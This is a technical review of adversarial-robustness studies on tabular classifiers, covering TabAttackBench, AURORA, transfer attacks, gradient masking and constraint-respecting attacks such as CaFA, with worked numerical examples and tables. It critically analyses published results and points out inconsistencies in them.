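Leaving out the failed Carlini–Wagner attack on the SVM, the shortest published average alterations for the two linear models are close on three datasets. Carlini and Wagner's attack on logistic regression and DeepFool on the SVM averaged 0.44 and 0.39 on Breast Cancer, 0.19 and 0.23 on Diabetes, and 0.24 for both on COMPAS. The fourfold gap that DeepFool produced on Breast Cancer therefore almost disappears. Logistic regression's shortest average is still longer than the SVM's on the other two datasets, at 0.52 against 0.11 on Adult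 and 0.58 against 0.41 on German Credit. These figures come from different attacks with different faults, so we cannot tell from them whether logistic regression's boundary is further from the records in those two datasets. The exact distances could be calculated from the models' weights. For the MLP, the shortest successful alteration of each record by any attack would give an upper bound on that record's distance from the boundary, but this cannot be worked out from the published averages. He and colleagues also report only one trained MLP per dataset, so we cannot tell how much its robustness would vary with different starting weights.

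## Comparisons on more datasets and at several attack strengths

The five-dataset study used a budget large enough to reverse nearly every decision, so its success rates could not show which classifiers were more robust. In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues ran attacks at seven budgets on eleven datasets. They dropped the SVM and added TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, two neural networks that use attention layers, as language models do. The benchmark can therefore help rank logistic regression and the MLP, but not SVMs.

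### Budgets and counting in TabAttackBench

Numerical features run from 0 to 1, and the attack budgets ε are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. At the largest budget, an ℓ∞ attack can move any feature from one end of its range to the other. PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, take ten steps of ε/10, for a total of only ε. PGD therefore can't always reach the best corner of the ℓ∞ box if its random start is too far away, which is why it sometimes does slightly worse than FGSM on logistic regression.

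Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool are designed without a budget, but the benchmark lists one for them too, presumably a limit on the ℓ2 distance that both minimise. If so, their budgets are not on the same scale as those of the ℓ∞ attacks. He and colleagues report that the ℓ∞ attacks need much lower budgets on the two wine datasets, but with 11 features an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to about 1. In the benchmark's preprint, He and colleagues add that DeepFool works on logits, which should prevent the long steps it took on logistic regression in the earlier study.

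As in the five-dataset study, the success rate includes records that the model already got wrong. On jm1, a dataset of software modules, Carlini and Wagner's attack has a success rate of 19.25% against logistic regression, which is exactly the model's error rate without an attack, and the average alteration is zero. FGSM reaches 100% on several datasets, so it must have pushed records away from their true class, leaving those the model already got wrong still misclassified.

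The table gives the results for six datasets, at a budget of 0.3 for FGSM and PGD and 1 for the other two attacks.

| Dataset | Classifier | Wrong before attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 16.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.0% | 83.3% |
| Adult | MLP | 16.6% | 29.9% | 29.1% | 24.1% | 41.4% |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 33.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 35.5% | 99.4% |
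| COMPAS | MLP | 32.6% | 84.1% | 93.0% | 42.5% | 99.4% |
| Electricity | Logistic regression | 33.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Electricity | MLP | 23.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Higgs | Logistic regression | 36.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Higgs | MLP | 27.7% | 87.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| house_16H | Logistic regression | 29.7% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 73.7% | 99.9% |
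| house_16H | MLP | 14.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| jm1 | Logistic regression | 19.3% | 95.7% | 95.0% | 19.3% | 34.4% |
| jm1 | MLP | 19.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 44.8% | 100.0% |

The models' ranking depends on the attack. FGSM had less success against the MLP on four of the six datasets, though the difference on Electricity was only 0.4 points. Carlini and Wagner's attack had less success against logistic regression on four, but its failures are weak evidence of robustness because FGSM found adversarial examples for most of the same records. DeepFool's 34% success rate on jm1 also reflects a failure of the attack. Many features in that dataset probably start near the end of their range, where clipping shortens the attack's steps. This would also explain why FGSM's average ℓ2 distance there was 0.69, half of what moving all 21 features by 0.3 would give.

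A fairer comparison uses the most successful attack on each model. Under those attacks, logistic regression and the MLP are both wrong on more than 99% of records in COMPAS, Electricity, Higgs and house_16H. On jm1, logistic regression is wrong less often than the MLP, by about four percentage points. The gap is large only on Adult, where logistic regression is wrong on 100% of records and the MLP on 41%.

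### Category columns and the MLP's advantage

The gap on Adult probably comes from the columns the attack could use. Adult has six numerical columns and 99 category columns in this benchmark. FGSM changed 43% of all columns (about 45) when it attacked logistic regression, but only 5% (about five) for the MLP. He and colleagues found the same pattern on all three datasets with categories, where FGSM changed 40–52% of the category columns for logistic regression and almost none for the three neural networks. They suggest that logistic regression encodes information in a way that makes categories more vulnerable.

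In an ordinary MLP, however, a category column has a gradient like any other input, and FGSM should move many of them. A more likely explanation is that no gradient reached these columns, perhaps because the software converted them to whole-number codes before the first layer. Three of the published figures fit this explanation:

- On Electricity, with seven numerical and seven category columns, FGSM changed seven columns for the MLP on average and PGD changed 10.5. PGD's random start shifts every column, and clipping undoes the downward shifts of columns that were already 0. That would leave about half of the category columns changed without any gradient.
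- On Adult, PGD changed half of the MLP's columns but had no more success than FGSM, as one would expect if its changes to the categories were random.
- Carlini and Wagner's attack changed nearly every column of the Adult records by a tiny amount. The average distance rounds to zero, yet the MLP's error rate rose from 16.6% to 24.1%, about the share of people in the less common income class. A model that cut 0.9999 down to 0 would lose every category and might well predict the more common class for everyone.

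He et al. do not consider this explanation, but checking their code would show whether it is correct. If it is, the attacker could change 105 columns when attacking logistic regression, while the attacker of the MLP could change six. The attacks on logistic regression also produced fractional category values, which no real record contains.

On Adult, FGSM at a budget of 0.3 had a success rate of 43% on TabTransformer and 90% on FT-Transformer, compared with 30% on the MLP. These results conflict with He and colleagues' reading of the benchmark as evidence that transformers are more robust than the MLP on that dataset.

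The three numerical datasets in the table avoid the problem. On Higgs, a set of simulated particle collisions, the MLP looks 13 points more robust under FGSM, but BIM, which takes smaller steps, fools it on 99.99% of records. FGSM's single long step evidently missed adversarial examples that BIM found.

### Success against budget

A curve of attack success against the budget ε starts at the error rate without an attack and shows how many more records the model misclassifies as ε grows. He et al. list the budget at which the curve levels off for each model and attack. The list includes 0.07, which is not in their stated set of budgets.

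| Dataset | Logistic regression, FGSM | MLP, FGSM | Logistic regression, PGD | MLP, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| COMPAS | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Electricity | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Higgs | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| house_16H | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| jm1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wine Quality, white | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
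| Wine Quality, red | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| phoneme | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| MiniBooNE | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

FGSM needs a larger budget against logistic regression than against the MLP on four datasets, a smaller one on two, and the same budget on five. For PGD, the counts are six, two and three. Where the budgets differ, the larger is 1.7 to 5 times the smaller. The two datasets where attacks on the MLP need the larger budget are Adult and COMPAS, in which most columns are categorical.

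Testing at a single attack budget can be misleading, as two datasets show. On jm1, FGSM succeeds against both models at a budget of 0.3, with success rates of 96% and almost 100%, but the MLP's curve levels off by 0.1, while logistic regression's keeps rising until 0.5. The preprint by He and colleagues describes a sudden jump on jm1 from the starting error rate to nearly complete success. If two models jump at different budgets, their success rates will be very far apart between the jumps but almost the same below or above both. On Higgs, both curves level off at 0.07, so a test at 0.3 uses more than four times the necessary budget and mostly measures how FGSM performs with an oversized step.

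Testing at several budgets can also reveal a faulty attack. Every alteration allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so a model's true vulnerability can't fall as ε grows. But BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer on MiniBooNE dropped from 100% to about 40% at the largest budget. The drop disappeared when the attack used more, smaller steps. Testing only at the largest budget would have made the model look more robust than it was.

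He et al. conclude that logistic regression is consistently the most vulnerable model on the numerical datasets. The attack budgets at which the curves level off don't support this, but they aren't decisive because a curve can climb early and still level off late. DeepFool's distances are more informative because they are averaged over all records. On house_16H, a housing dataset, the average ℓ2 distance was 0.33 for logistic regression and 0.07 for the MLP. An attack can overestimate the MLP's distance but not underestimate it, so logistic regression's boundary seems to be further away.

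Needing a larger FGSM budget on house_16H doesn't make logistic regression the better model, because it is 15.5 points less accurate than the MLP there and seems to make little use of the features. The benchmark also adds random Gaussian noise to the records, with an average ℓ2 length of about 0.8 on this dataset. The noise left logistic regression's error rate at 29.7% but raised the MLP's from 14% to 47%. On jm1, similar noise left logistic regression's error rate at 19.3% and raised the MLP's from 19% to 66%. A model that predicts the more common class for almost every record would have similarly steady error rates. Logistic regression is also 8 to 10 points less accurate on Electricity and phoneme, the other two datasets where it needed the larger FGSM budget.

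### Discounting implausible examples

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that gives less weight to attacks that produce implausible records. The evaluation covers one model, CatBoost's boosted trees, and 1,000 records from one network traffic dataset, GeNIS. The model uses two numerical and two categorical features. AURORA grew out of a master's dissertation, *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025), which also includes a case study of an MLP.

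AURORA measures the Euclidean distance for numerical features, counts the changed columns for categorical ones, and adds the two. It then compares the total with a threshold,

T = 2C + the sum of |median| over the numerical features,

where C is the number of categorical features. Changing one category for another alters two columns, hence the 2. Each categorical feature with an invalid value adds T/10 to a distance that already exceeds the threshold. If x is the excess over T, AURORA multiplies the success rate by

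- 1 when there is no excess,
- 1 − 0.9x/T when x is at most T,
- T/(20(x − T/2)) when x is larger.

None of the attacks in the table uses gradients. Each percentage is the share of predictions that changed. The constrained versions repair each record after the attack by rounding whole-number features and keeping only the strongest category.

| Attack | Distance | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
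|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 2.05 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| HopSkipJump, unconstrained | 147.22 | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| Boundary Attack, unconstrained | 147.22 | 68.8% | 0.1% |
| HopSkipJump, constrained | 4.0 | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack, constrained | 2.0 | 9.4% | 10.2% |

With a threshold of 4.03, the multiplier for unconstrained HopSkipJump is about 0.0014, which lowers its rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. The unconstrained attacks fall from second and third place to the bottom of the table. The experiment includes only one model, so the adjustment can't change how classifiers rank. The rise from 9.4% to 10.2% must be an error, since the adjustment can only lower a rate.

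The two categorical features contribute 4 of the threshold's 4.03, so an attack can change both without penalty, while the numerical features add almost nothing. In a purely numerical table with features centred near zero, the threshold T would be close to zero, and AURORA would discount almost any alteration.

A discounted attack also does not measure how vulnerable the model is. AURORA combines the adjusted rates with the loss of accuracy into a score from 0 to 100. CatBoost scores 65 under the attacks suited to tables and 83 under the unconstrained ones, or 13 and 73 if only the most effective attacks count. Silva and colleagues warn that, as the higher scores show, testing a model with unsuitable attacks could lead a user to mistake it for a robust one.

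### Differences between datasets and between classifiers

In *TabAttackBench*, the dataset matters more than the choice between logistic regression and the MLP. On the four datasets in the first table where DeepFool fooled both models on at least 99% of records, its average distance for logistic regression ranges from 0.014 on Higgs to 0.33 on house_16H, a factor of 23. For the MLP, it ranges from 0.019 on Higgs to 0.27 on COMPAS, a factor of 14. The two models' distances on the same dataset differ by at most a factor of 4.9, and by a factor of less than 1.4 on Higgs and COMPAS.

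Min–max scaling may explain some of the variation between datasets, because a few extreme values squeeze the other records together and shrink their distances to the boundary. This affects both classifiers alike, so it inflates differences between datasets more than differences between classifiers on the same dataset. An average over a handful of datasets still depends heavily on which ones a researcher picks, because Adult and COMPAS favour the MLP, while house_16H and jm1 favour logistic regression.

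These two studies and the five-dataset study do not report the uncertainty of their robustness results. He and colleagues say they averaged their benchmark's measurements over five independent runs, but they also fixed the random seed at 42 for splitting the data, training the models and generating the attacks. Runs with the same seed would be identical, and the results table has no standard deviations. Silva and colleagues report one trained model and one sample of records.

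Sampling error is small on the larger test sets. For logistic regression on jm1, with 2,177 test records, the standard error of FGSM's success rate is about 0.4 points, so the choice of test records does not explain the four-point gap to the MLP. The gap could still be due to chance in training, because an MLP trained from different random initial weights learns a different boundary. None of the three studies measures how much this changes its robustness.

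## Attacks made on one classifier and tried on another

When an attack on an MLP fails, either the network is robust or its gradients were a poor guide for the attack. A transfer attack can help distinguish the two. It builds adversarial examples on one model, the surrogate, and tests them on another, the target, without using the target's gradients. If the target misclassifies an altered record that it had originally classified correctly, an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget, even if a direct attack found none. If the target still classifies the record correctly, the result is inconclusive, because the alteration was designed for the surrogate's decision boundary.

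The one-feature network with the score 0.4 + 0.2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.6) is an example. At x = 0.5, FGSM fails at every budget because the network's gradient leads it away from the boundary. Class −1 lies to the right, so a logistic regression trained on similar data would have a negative weight, and FGSM on that model would move the record to the right. With a budget of 0.3, the record would reach x = 0.8, which the network misclassifies with a score of −0.04. A linear surrogate would also make the attack succeed on the kernel SVM example in which the slope was accurate but led away from the boundary.

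### Early experiments on digits and malware

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested transfer between five kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network, on the MNIST digits. The linear SVM misclassified 91.43% of the images altered to fool logistic regression. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which classifier the images had been altered to fool.

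That result doesn't carry over to MLPs on tables. The network's four convolutional layers combine neighbouring pixels, and the columns of a table have no such neighbours. The lowest rate may also come from the decision tree, because attacks made on the tree altered the inputs less than a tenth as much as those made on logistic regression, the SVM or the network.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked a model hosted by Amazon without knowing its type or its weights. They started with 100 digits, used 800 queries to get labels from the service, trained a logistic regression on those labels and attacked that regression with FGSM at ε = 0.3. Amazon's model classified 92.17% of the unaltered test digits correctly but misclassified 96.19% of the altered ones. The service also used logistic regression, so this was a transfer between two linear models.

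Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much of an attack's strength survives the transfer. An ℓ2 attack of size ε follows the surrogate's gradient. If the target's loss is close to linear over that distance, it rises by

ε · cos θ · ‖∇ₓL‖₂,

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the target's loss and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A direct attack would raise the loss by ε‖∇ₓL‖₂, so the cosine is the share of the attack's strength that remains.

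For ℓ∞ attacks on linear models, the same reasoning leads to a rule about signs. FGSM moves each feature according to the sign of the surrogate's weight. Let q be the share of the target's total weight ‖w‖₁ that lies on features where the two models' weights have opposite signs. The transferred attack then changes the target's score by

(1 − 2q) · ε‖w‖₁

instead of ε‖w‖₁. Take the earlier classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5), which gave the record (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) a score of 0.7. If the surrogate's weights are (1.5, −1, −0.2), the signs differ only on the third feature, which has one-seventh of the target's weight. The transferred attack needs a budget of 0.28 to bring the score to zero, while a direct attack needs 0.2.

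Demontis and colleagues tested their analysis on MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9. Their classifiers included logistic regression, linear and Gaussian SVMs, and MLPs with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. They trained each type once with strong regularisation and once with weak, and used separate images for the surrogates and the targets. The attacks followed the score rather than the training loss, so the flat part of the hinge loss had no effect on them.

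Within each type of classifier, the strongly regularised model was harder to fool directly and was also a better surrogate. Its loss changed less when the training images changed, so an attack on it was less likely to exploit a quirk of one training set. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the images worked about as well as those trained on all of them.

The nonlinear classifiers also tended to be less vulnerable than the linear ones. The main findings held on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that is closer to tabular data. Each app is a record of binary features, such as the permissions it requests, and the attacker could add up to 30 features but remove none. But both datasets have far more features than a typical small table, with 784 pixels in the image dataset and 5,000 selected features in DREBIN. A gradient attack on a nonlinear model can also miss adversarial examples, so the nonlinear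 classifiers' advantage may be smaller than it looked.

### Logistic regression and the linear SVM on Breast Cancer

The most direct evidence on small numerical tables comes from Scholten's bachelor thesis of July 2026, which is not peer-reviewed. Scholten attacked logistic regression, the linear SVM and TabPFN on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset, using PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts. The features were standardised, so a budget of 0.25 let the attack move all 30 features by up to a quarter of a standard deviation each.

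The table gives the number of test records on which each direct attack succeeded. The percentages, calculated from the reported accuracies, are shares of the records that the model had classified correctly. The last two columns give the transfer rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples made on one linear model that the other also misclassified.

| Budget | Logistic regression (137 correct) | Linear SVM (136 correct) | TabPFN (139 correct) | Logistic regression to SVM | SVM to logistic regression |
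|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39 (28%) | 49 (36%) | 12 (9%) | 100% | 75.5% |
| 0.5 | 94 (69%) | 101 (74%) | 24 (17%) | 100% | 91.1% |
| 0.75 | 122 (89%) | 128 (94%) | 42 (30%) | 100% | 95.3% |
| 1 | 133 (97%) | 134 (99%) | 56 (40%) | 100% | 99.3% |

With these settings, PGD always finds the optimal ℓ∞ perturbation against a linear model, so the first two columns of results are exact. The linear SVM was more vulnerable than logistic regression at every budget, most clearly at the smaller ones.

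The transfer rates make it possible to check whether the gap at 0.25 could be due to chance in which records were tested. Including ordinary errors, logistic regression was wrong on 44 records and the SVM on 55. All 39 altered records that fooled logistic regression also fooled the SVM, so logistic regression failed alone on at most five records, its own ordinary errors. If it failed alone on all five, the SVM failed alone on 16. If the two models were equally robust, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 5 would occur about 3% of the time, and the other possible splits are even less likely.

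So the difference is probably real for these two trained models. It may not hold for logistic regression and SVMs in general, because Scholten used one split of the data, and a stronger penalty on the SVM's weights might have reversed the order. The shortest average alterations that He and colleagues published for the same dataset differ in the same direction, but only slightly.

The high transfer rates mean that the two boundaries have similar orientations. By the rule about signs, the two models must mostly agree on whether raising a feature makes a tumour look more or less dangerous, at least for features with large weights. The sizes of the weights can still differ, and so can the distances between the boundaries and the records.

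The difference in distance also explains part of the asymmetry at 0.25. Logistic regression misclassified 37 of the SVM's 49 adversarial examples. Even the best attack could make logistic regression misclassify only 39 of the records it had classified correctly, so the 12 examples that failed to transfer don't all show that the attack went in the wrong direction.

Transfer rates at large budgets are less informative about the boundaries. At ε = 1, a transferred attack that keeps 80% of its strength acts like a direct attack at ε = 0.8. Direct attacks already fool both models on about 90% of records at ε = 0.75, so almost any reasonably aligned surrogate would have a high transfer rate.

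### How transfer exposed TabPFN

TabPFN looked much more robust than the linear models under direct attack. At ε = 1, PGD made it misclassify 40% of the records it had classified correctly, compared with 97% for logistic regression. But TabPFN misclassified 92% to 97% of the adversarial examples that Scholten had built by attacking the two linear models.

At ε = 0.25, direct PGD fooled TabPFN on 12 records, while the alterations made on the SVM left it wrong on 45. At ε = 1, the figures were 56 and 129. Up to three of the transferred cases at each budget may be records that TabPFN got wrong before they were altered, because the transfer rate counts those too. The transferred attack therefore fooled TabPFN on at least 126 of 139 records (91%) at ε = 1 and at least 42 (30%) at ε = 0.25. The 30% is slightly above the exact figure of 28% for logistic regression, so TabPFN appeared more robust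 than logistic regression at that budget only because direct PGD missed records that the transferred attack fooled.

This is gradient masking. Alterations that would fool TabPFN existed, and a linear model was enough to find them, but TabPFN's own gradients did not lead to them. More random restarts helped PGD more consistently than more steps did, which suggests that many of its starting points could not produce a successful attack. None of the direct attacks Scholten tried on TabPFN did as well as the transferred ones.

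On synthetic data, TabPFN resisted FGSM better than the linear models once ε exceeded 0.5, but a stronger direct attack, PGD with five steps and five restarts, removed most of that advantage. The Breast Cancer result shows that switching from FGSM to PGD isn't always enough to check robustness.

### Four more datasets

Scholten repeated the transfer experiment on the four other datasets, using only FGSM. The table shows how many records TabPFN misclassified after each attack. The direct column excludes records that TabPFN misclassified even without an attack. The other columns were calculated from the transfer rates and may include some of those records. They count only alterations that had also fooled the linear model.

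| Dataset | Budget | Direct attack on TabPFN | Built on logistic regression | Built on linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (1,151 records) | 0.25 | 404 | 796 | 800 |
| | 0.5 | 479 | 955 | 961 |
| | 1 | 556 | 1,055 | 1,058 |
| Connectionist Bench (52) | 0.25 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| | 0.5 | 4 | 38 | 37 |
| | 1 | 8 | 43 | 42 |
| Ionosphere (88) | 0.25 | 24 | 30 | 21 |
| | 0.5 | 50 | 61 | 56 |
| | 1 | 66 | 67 | 65 |
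| Haberman (77) | 0.25 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| | 1 | 36 | 7 | 6 |

Spambase shows the same pattern as Breast Cancer on a much larger test set, with the transferred attacks causing about twice as many errors as the direct one. Some of this gap may disappear with PGD, since FGSM is a weak attack on a curved boundary. On Ionosphere the direct and transferred attacks did about equally well, even though the transfer rates at ε = 1 were above 80%. A high transfer rate is therefore a sign of gradient masking only if the transferred attack also finds adversarial examples that the direct attack missed.

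The direct attack did better on Haberman. FGSM at ε = 1 fooled the linear models on only six or seven records each, perhaps because these models put nearly every patient in the more common class. A transfer rate of 100% means little with so few adversarial examples.

Some of the published success counts for Ionosphere and Connectionist Bench can't be right, because they exceed the number of records that the model classified correctly before the attack. The accuracies for Ionosphere imply 76 correctly classified records for logistic regression and 77 for the SVM, yet each has 79 successes at ε = 1. On Connectionist Bench, logistic regression has 43 successes from 42 correctly classified records.

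The accuracies and the attacks may come from different runs. On Connectionist Bench, the number of successful attacks stops rising at ε = 0.5, with 43 for logistic regression and 42 for the SVM, as would happen if every record the models classified correctly had been attacked successfully by then. If so, the true accuracies would be about 83% and 81%, and the SVM's lead of almost ten points would disappear. An error of this size would matter less for the transfer between the two linear models, which was at least 90% in both directions on Spambase, Ionosphere and Connectionist Bench at every value of ε.

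### Transfer between larger tabular models

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, using three datasets: LCLD (loan applications), URL (phishing links) and WIDS (survival in intensive care). They attacked TabPFN and TabICL, another pretrained model for tables, along with five specialised neural networks, random forests and XGBoost. They did not attack logistic regression, SVMs or plain MLPs.

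The two direct attacks were CAPGD, a form of PGD that also respects rules between features, and CAA, which runs CAPGD and then a search that needs only the model's outputs. The table gives the share of positive-class records that each pretrained model still classified correctly. The last column gives this share for the most damaging transfer from any of the seven other models, with CAA as the attack on the surrogate.

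| Target | Dataset | No attack | CAPGD | CAA | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | LCLD | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 9.9% |
| TabPFN | URL | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% | 62.5% |
| TabPFN | WIDS | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% | 50.4% |
| TabICL | LCLD | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| TabICL | URL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |
| TabICL | WIDS | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% | 56.4% |

TabICL on the URL data is the clearest case of gradient masking here. It classified 82.9% of the records correctly under a gradient attack, but only 17.5% when given adversarial examples made on RLN, one of the specialised networks. CAA lowered accuracy almost as far without a surrogate, so a search that doesn't rely on gradients can reveal the same weakness. Scholten's direct attacks on TabPFN all used gradients, which may be one reason transfer added so much.

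The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal, so a transferred attack may fail simply because it was built on the wrong model. On LCLD, TabPFN's accuracy was 9.9% on examples built on one specialised network, VIME, and 52.1% on those built on another, STG. STG was itself hard to attack, and Djilani and colleagues tested every altered record on the target, including those that had not fooled the surrogate. Scholten's transfer rates exclude such failures, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. On WIDS, examples built on TabICL reduced TabPFN's accuracy to 46.2%, slightly lower than the 49.2% under CAPGD, the direct gradient attack. Examples built on the seven other models were less effective than CAPGD.

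The surrogate's training data can matter too. When Djilani and colleagues used one copy of TabPFN to attack another on LCLD, the target's accuracy was 9.2% when both copies had the same training records. It was 32.6% when the surrogate had other records from the same source, and 46.0% when it had only a tenth of the target's records. Scholten appears to have trained all the models on the same split, which makes transfer easier than it would be for an outside attacker. That helps in detecting gradient masking, where the aim is to find as many adversarial examples as possible.

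### What remains unknown about MLPs

Neither study tried adversarial examples from logistic regression or an SVM on a plain MLP. Scholten attacked MLPs only directly and only on synthetic data. Each dataset had five features, 500 training records and 25 test records, so one test record changes a result by at least four percentage points. The thesis gives the number of datasets as three, but its charts show five. Scholten also generated each class as a single cluster, well separated from the other, so an MLP is unlikely to learn a strongly curved boundary.

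Under PGD, the MLP was less vulnerable than TabPFN up to a budget of about 0.7, beyond which the error bars overlapped. Scholten ran the linear models in a separate experiment with fewer PGD steps, so the charts don't provide a fair ranking of all three classifiers.

A second MLP was trained adversarially, on records altered by PGD in each pass through the data. It was about as vulnerable as the first. The training was mild, since it limited alterations to 0.1, while the test attacks went up to 1. On similar synthetic data, even attacks at 0.5 rarely made the linear models misclassify records, so alterations of 0.1 probably brought few training records near the boundary. The result is weak evidence about what stronger adversarial training could do for an MLP.

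Attacks transfer well between logistic regression and the linear SVM because each model has a single direction of attack that applies to every record, and the two learn similar directions from the same data. This result can't replace tests on an MLP, whose boundary may follow the same general direction but bend towards some records from another side. Adversarial examples from a linear model would miss those bends, so their failure against the MLP would not show that it is more robust.

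If an MLP resists PGD but misclassifies the records altered to fool logistic regression, its apparent robustness is at least partly due to gradient masking. In a study that has already attacked both models, this test requires only the MLP's predictions on those existing records.

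## Attacks limited to records that could exist

The attacks described so far can produce a loan that runs for 57.6 months. A classifier may misclassify that record, but no applicant could submit it, so counting it as a successful attack overstates the danger. A feasible attack is limited to altered records that could occur in the real data.

*Constrained Adaptive Attack*, by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, distinguishes four kinds of rule: some features can't change, each feature has a minimum and maximum, some features take only whole numbers or categories, and some depend on others. In the LCLD loan data, the term must be 36 or 60 months, and a client can't have more open accounts than total accounts. *TabularBench*, by the same three researchers, treats 19 of the loan features as fixed because the lender controls them.

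### One loan application

Take an invented linear classifier that rejects an application when the score is positive. It scales each feature to 0–1.

| Feature | Application | Range | Scaled value | Weight | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 15% | 5% to 25% | 0.5 | 3 | The lender sets it |
| Loan amount | $21,000 | $1,000 to $41,000 | 0.5 | 1 | Within the range |
| Term | 60 months | 36 to 60 months | 1 | 1 | 36 or 60 months |
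| Open accounts | 10 | 0 to 40 | 0.25 | −0.5 | Whole number, at most the total |
| Total accounts | 12 | 0 to 40 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Whole number |

With an offset of −2.425, the score is 0.6. The absolute values of the weights sum to 6, so an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 can bring the score to zero. The altered application has an interest rate of 13%, an amount of $17,000, a term of 57.6 months, and 14 open accounts but only eight accounts in total. Of these values, only the loan amount is still acceptable.

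If the attacker can't change the interest rate, its weight drops out of the formula. The minimal perturbation becomes |s(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights on the features that can change, here 0.6/3 = 0.2. Fixing a feature with a share r of the total absolute weight multiplies the minimal perturbation by 1/(1 − r), as long as the other features can change by that much.

The loan term has only two possible values, at opposite ends of its range, so an attack with a budget below 1 can't change it either. The absolute values of the remaining weights sum to 2, which gives a minimal perturbation of 0.3, but that perturbation would give the applicant 22 open accounts out of a total of zero. If open accounts can't exceed total accounts, changing the two account features can lower the score by only 0.025, for example by making all 12 accounts open. Requesting the smallest loan lowers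 the score by another 0.5, leaving it still positive at 0.075.

No feasible change smaller than 1 reverses the decision, so the minimal perturbation is ten times what it was without rules. But the applicant only has to ask for a 36-month loan, which lowers the score by 1. The ℓ∞ distance makes this look like the largest possible change, although it means ticking a different box. (The lender might also quote a different interest rate for the shorter term, which the example ignores.)

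Rules can also change which of two classifiers is more robust. Suppose a second linear classifier gives the same application a score of 0.6, and the absolute values of its weights sum to 5, including 1 for the interest rate. If every feature can change, its minimal perturbation is 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the first classifier. If the interest rate is fixed, its minimal perturbation is 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the first classifier, so the first is more robust.

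### How CaFA finds feasible examples

Few datasets come with a written list of rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage attack that learns the rules from the training data.

CaFA begins by searching for denial constraints, which are sets of conditions that can't all hold for any pair of records. They can express rules such as "a client whom the bank has never contacted can't have a result from an earlier campaign". The search tolerates a small share of exceptions, so that one faulty record doesn't rule out a useful constraint. CaFA then ranks the constraints by how short they are, how well the data support them and how rarely they are violated, and keeps the top 5,000.

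CaFA then runs TabPGD, a version of PGD for tabular data. TabPGD changes each feature by a step proportional to the feature's range, then rounds whole-number features. For a categorical feature, it adds up each one-hot column's gradients over successive steps and switches to the category with the largest total, so the feature always has exactly one valid category. It stops as soon as the model misclassifies the record. To alter fewer features, CaFA can repeat this attack up to 30 times, each time freezing the feature that contributed least.

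The budget, 1/30 of each feature's range in the main experiments, applies only to numerical features. If the loan table stored the term as a category, TabPGD could change it from 60 to 36 months under any budget.

Finally, CaFA checks the altered record against the learned constraints. If the record violates any, CaFA lets some of its features change, and a logic solver searches for values of those features that satisfy every constraint. CaFA uses a binary search to keep the number of these features small, and never lets more than half of the features change. The solver doesn't take the classifier's output into account, so this repair can undo the misclassification.

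Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on MLPs with five hidden layers and on TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data. The MLP results are shares of all attacked records, including those the MLP misclassified before the attack.

| Attack on the MLP | Phishing | Bank Marketing | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, all errors | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD, feasible errors only | 0.3% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
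| CaFA before repair, feasible errors only | 47.4% | 16.0% | 20.4% |
| CaFA after repair, feasible errors only | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |

PGD's results are misleading whether or not infeasible errors are counted. Counting all errors makes the MLP look defenceless, while counting only feasible ones makes it look almost invulnerable on Phishing, even though CaFA found feasible errors for more than half of the records. The comparison exaggerates the contrast, because PGD ran with a budget of 100, which is practically no limit, and would probably have violated fewer constraints with a smaller one.

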